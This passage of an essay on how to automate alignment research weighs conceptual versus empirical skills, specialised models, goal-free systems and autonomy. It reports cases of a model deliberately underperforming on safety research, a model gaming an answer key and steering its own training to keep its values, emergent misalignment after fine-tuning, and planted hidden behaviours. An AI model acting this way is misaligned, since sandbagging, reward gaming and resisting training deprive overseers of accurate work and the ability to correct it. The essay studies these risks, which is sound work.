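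Recent models give some support to this view. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects cases that resemble scheming but don't quite amount to it. They include GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance on safety research and Claude Fable 5.2's attempt to steer its own training to preserve its values. In one training task, Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. It reasoned that training would penalise an honest answer relative to one chosen to score well. A well-meaning assistant that reasons this way could still distort a research project.

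Supporters answer that current models are already trustworthy enough for greater skill to be useful. One of them finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1, and mostly credits ordinary capability work. Some work on trust, such as making AI graders harder to fool, also looks a lot like capability work. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny also think it is safer to hand research over to a less capable model, so they would develop the skills that alignment research needs before general ability rises further.

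People need to trust an agent more when its work is harder to check. The agent's motives matter less if it proposes a training method and a hidden test confirms that the method works. But when it proposes a new account of what alignment means, people have few ways to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Better conceptual skill is therefore most useful in the work that requires the most trust.

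williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, thinks that specialisation could also make models less trustworthy. According to williawa, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what prevents this from turning into scheming. Better reasoning could therefore produce coherently misaligned agents sooner, leaving less time to use AI for narrower and safer tasks. The post that williawa criticises, *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, calls this danger "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". It nevertheless expects safety to gain more than scheming does.

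The behaviour of Fable 5.2 fits williawa's argument, since thinking about what training will reward is a kind of conceptual reasoning. But Fable 5.2 is a general model, so holding back on specialisation might only delay such behaviour. The motives in these cases also don't look malicious. N8 Programs describes another model, GLM-5.3, avoiding dishonest shortcuts out of concern that they could spoil the training data. Comparing models of similar general ability could test williawa's claim. If it is right, those with higher scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index should scheme more often.

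### Leaving empirical skill to the companies

Both sides agree that the skills needed to run alignment experiments are very similar to those needed for AI research in general, so companies will develop them anyway. Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that specifying better measures is a priority but speeding up this part of the work isn't.

Cotton-Barratt calls the automation of conceptual research "somewhat fraught" because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good overall because it would help with alignment and with broader questions about how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Forethought suggests mostly modest projects, such as selecting training data, building software that gets more out of existing models, finding ways to learn from past conceptual research, or designing benchmarks. Even a good idea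 for a benchmark would be useful, since somebody else could build the benchmark.

Better measures seem the safest of these investments, but how safe they are depends on what they measure. A test of whether a model deceives its users gives companies a safety target, but a test of conceptual skill gives them a capability target. Opponents want to avoid giving companies a capability target, while frmsaul proposes a public leaderboard in the hope of doing so. Redwood Research shares LMCA only on request, although the scores are public.

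Cotton-Barratt describes a more ambitious possibility, in which a model that already cares about being aligned, and is honest with itself, could help decide how training should change it. Ordinary training pushes a model towards whatever earns a reward, whereas this model would consider whether a change would make it more aligned. It is difficult to know whether the model is good enough to start with. Fable 5.2's attempt to preserve its values shows how hard it may be to tell welcome participation in training from resistance to it.

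It is less clear whether companies' work on empirical skill will benefit alignment and capabilities equally. Future agents may do very well on tasks that take hours but still fail at those that take months. Capability researchers would then need long experiments, while many alignment questions could still be studied in short ones. Chen and colleagues fear the opposite, because some alignment failures may appear only after days of work. Both views could be right about different failures, so it may be best to use automated experiments first on failures that appear quickly.

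### Whether a narrow model is safer

In 2022, OpenAI assumed that narrower models would be easier to align. That is plausible for a program that only predicts the results of one kind of experiment, but an assistant that plans experiments, writes code and interprets the results needs broad abilities. A "narrow" research model is therefore likely to be a general model with extra training, which may add a speciality without removing anything dangerous.

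Specialised training may also change a model in unexpected ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave disturbing answers to some unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, didn't show this effect. The first model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

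This matters for safety research because its materials contain many examples of misbehaviour. A red-teaming assistant might train on thousands of attempts to make other models deceive people. Betley's result suggests that the examples should make the legitimate purpose clear. Training documents can also affect a model's behaviour, as when Sheshadri and colleagues used invented reports to plant hidden behaviours. Papers about how Claude or GPT misbehaves might similarly influence a model with that name, though the Sheshadri experiment didn't test this.

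Demski noticed a milder change in early versions of Claude. Anthropic had trained them with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses written principles to criticise and improve its own answers. As Demski understood it, the company only wanted Claude to be able to explain how it was made. But whenever Demski discussed an alignment problem, Claude tried to present Constitutional AI as the solution, even when the argument made little sense. This was one user's experience, but it illustrates how a research assistant that favours its maker's theories could unintentionally narrow the range of ideas the field pursues.

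These cases are consistent with the claim that skills spread only a little between fields, because a model's general character may change even when its abilities in other fields do not. A team that trains a specialised assistant should therefore audit its behaviour on unrelated tasks as well as check that it has become better at research.

Another proposal is to build models without goals, rather than models limited to one subject. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would report the uncertainty in their outputs. People could use the system to speed up research, including on AI safety, or to estimate whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio founded a nonprofit,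 LawZero, to develop the idea.

A system that only answers questions would suit some of the work that assistants now do badly. For example, it could estimate how likely a safety claim is, given all the evidence, without having an interest in the answer. It is less clear how useful it would be for experiments. Wen and colleagues' agents made progress because they could act, see a score and change their approach. Some critics argue that any very capable researcher must choose its steps with a result in mind, which is already a kind of goal. Somebody could also easily turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

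### Working alone or with a researcher

Demski objects to autonomy partly on practical grounds. A typical assistant starts writing before it has the whole request. Demski's brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. He had a specific idea, but Bing immediately gave him a list of general advice. Asking what kind of game he wanted would have been more useful.

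According to Demski, companies prefer autonomous AI for reasons that have little to do with what experts need. Finished pictures or programs are easier to collect as training data than records of people working together. A button that does the whole job is also easier to imagine than a good shared workflow, and it appeals to the managers who control budgets.

Demski thinks an automated alignment researcher was the wrong goal for OpenAI's Superalignment team, because a plan to use AI to accelerate alignment research still has to specify what that research is. If that research is itself using AI to accelerate alignment research, the plan has no content. Demski would therefore build tools for researchers who have their own approach, and pair those researchers with engineers who improve the tools in response to their feedback.

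That feedback should be more detailed than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In Demski's proposal, a researcher highlights a bad passage and chooses or writes a correction. The software suggests a change to the assistant's written principles that would prevent the mistake, and shows how it would affect other answers. The researcher revises the change until the side effects are acceptable. A tool like this might have revealed Claude's enthusiasm for Constitutional AI before it spread to every conversation.

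However, autonomous agents' results on problems with a fixed score are too good to dismiss. People had chosen those problems, which answers part of Demski's worry about empty plans. Chen and colleagues' agents were speeding up a definite task, reducing ten known failures. The worry applies much more to a plan in which AI also decides what counts as alignment. Agents did badly at open-ended decisions in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and Li and colleagues' agent built much harder benchmarks when a person gave it detailed direction.

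Collaboration has drawbacks too. Li and colleagues' simulated users had to put more effort into correcting the models trained to work with them, and the researchers' interventions in Arcadia Impact's blog project had no lasting effect. A researcher who supervises every step also becomes the slowest part of the project. It therefore makes sense for researchers to focus on the goal, the measure and helping the agent when it is stuck, and to let it work alone the rest of the time.

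### Conditions that favour each choice

| Choice | Better supported when | Less supported when |
|---|---|---|
| Improve conceptual skill | Tests show little gain in AI research ability, and people can check the model's arguments | Companies could use the same technique for AI research, or the model shows signs of scheming |
| Leave empirical skill to AI companies | The task mostly needs coding and experiments that companies already train for | The task is specific to safety and has little commercial value |
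| Invest in better measures | Agents can raise scores but people lack scores worth raising | The measure would mainly become a new target for general capability |
| Give a general model instructions, sources and tools | The model already has the skill, or the team changes models often | The model still fails with good instructions and tools |
| Train a specialised model | There are enough good examples or a reliable grader, and audits find no unwanted changes elsewhere | The examples show misbehaviour without a clear legitimate purpose |
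| Use a system without goals | The task is to answer questions or judge evidence | Progress depends on running many experiments and reacting to the results |
| Let an agent work alone | People have fixed the goal and kept an independent test hidden | Success depends on judgement that no test captures |
| Have a researcher work with the assistant | The goal is still unclear, or the agent tends to give up good ideas | The task consists of many routine variations on a settled design |
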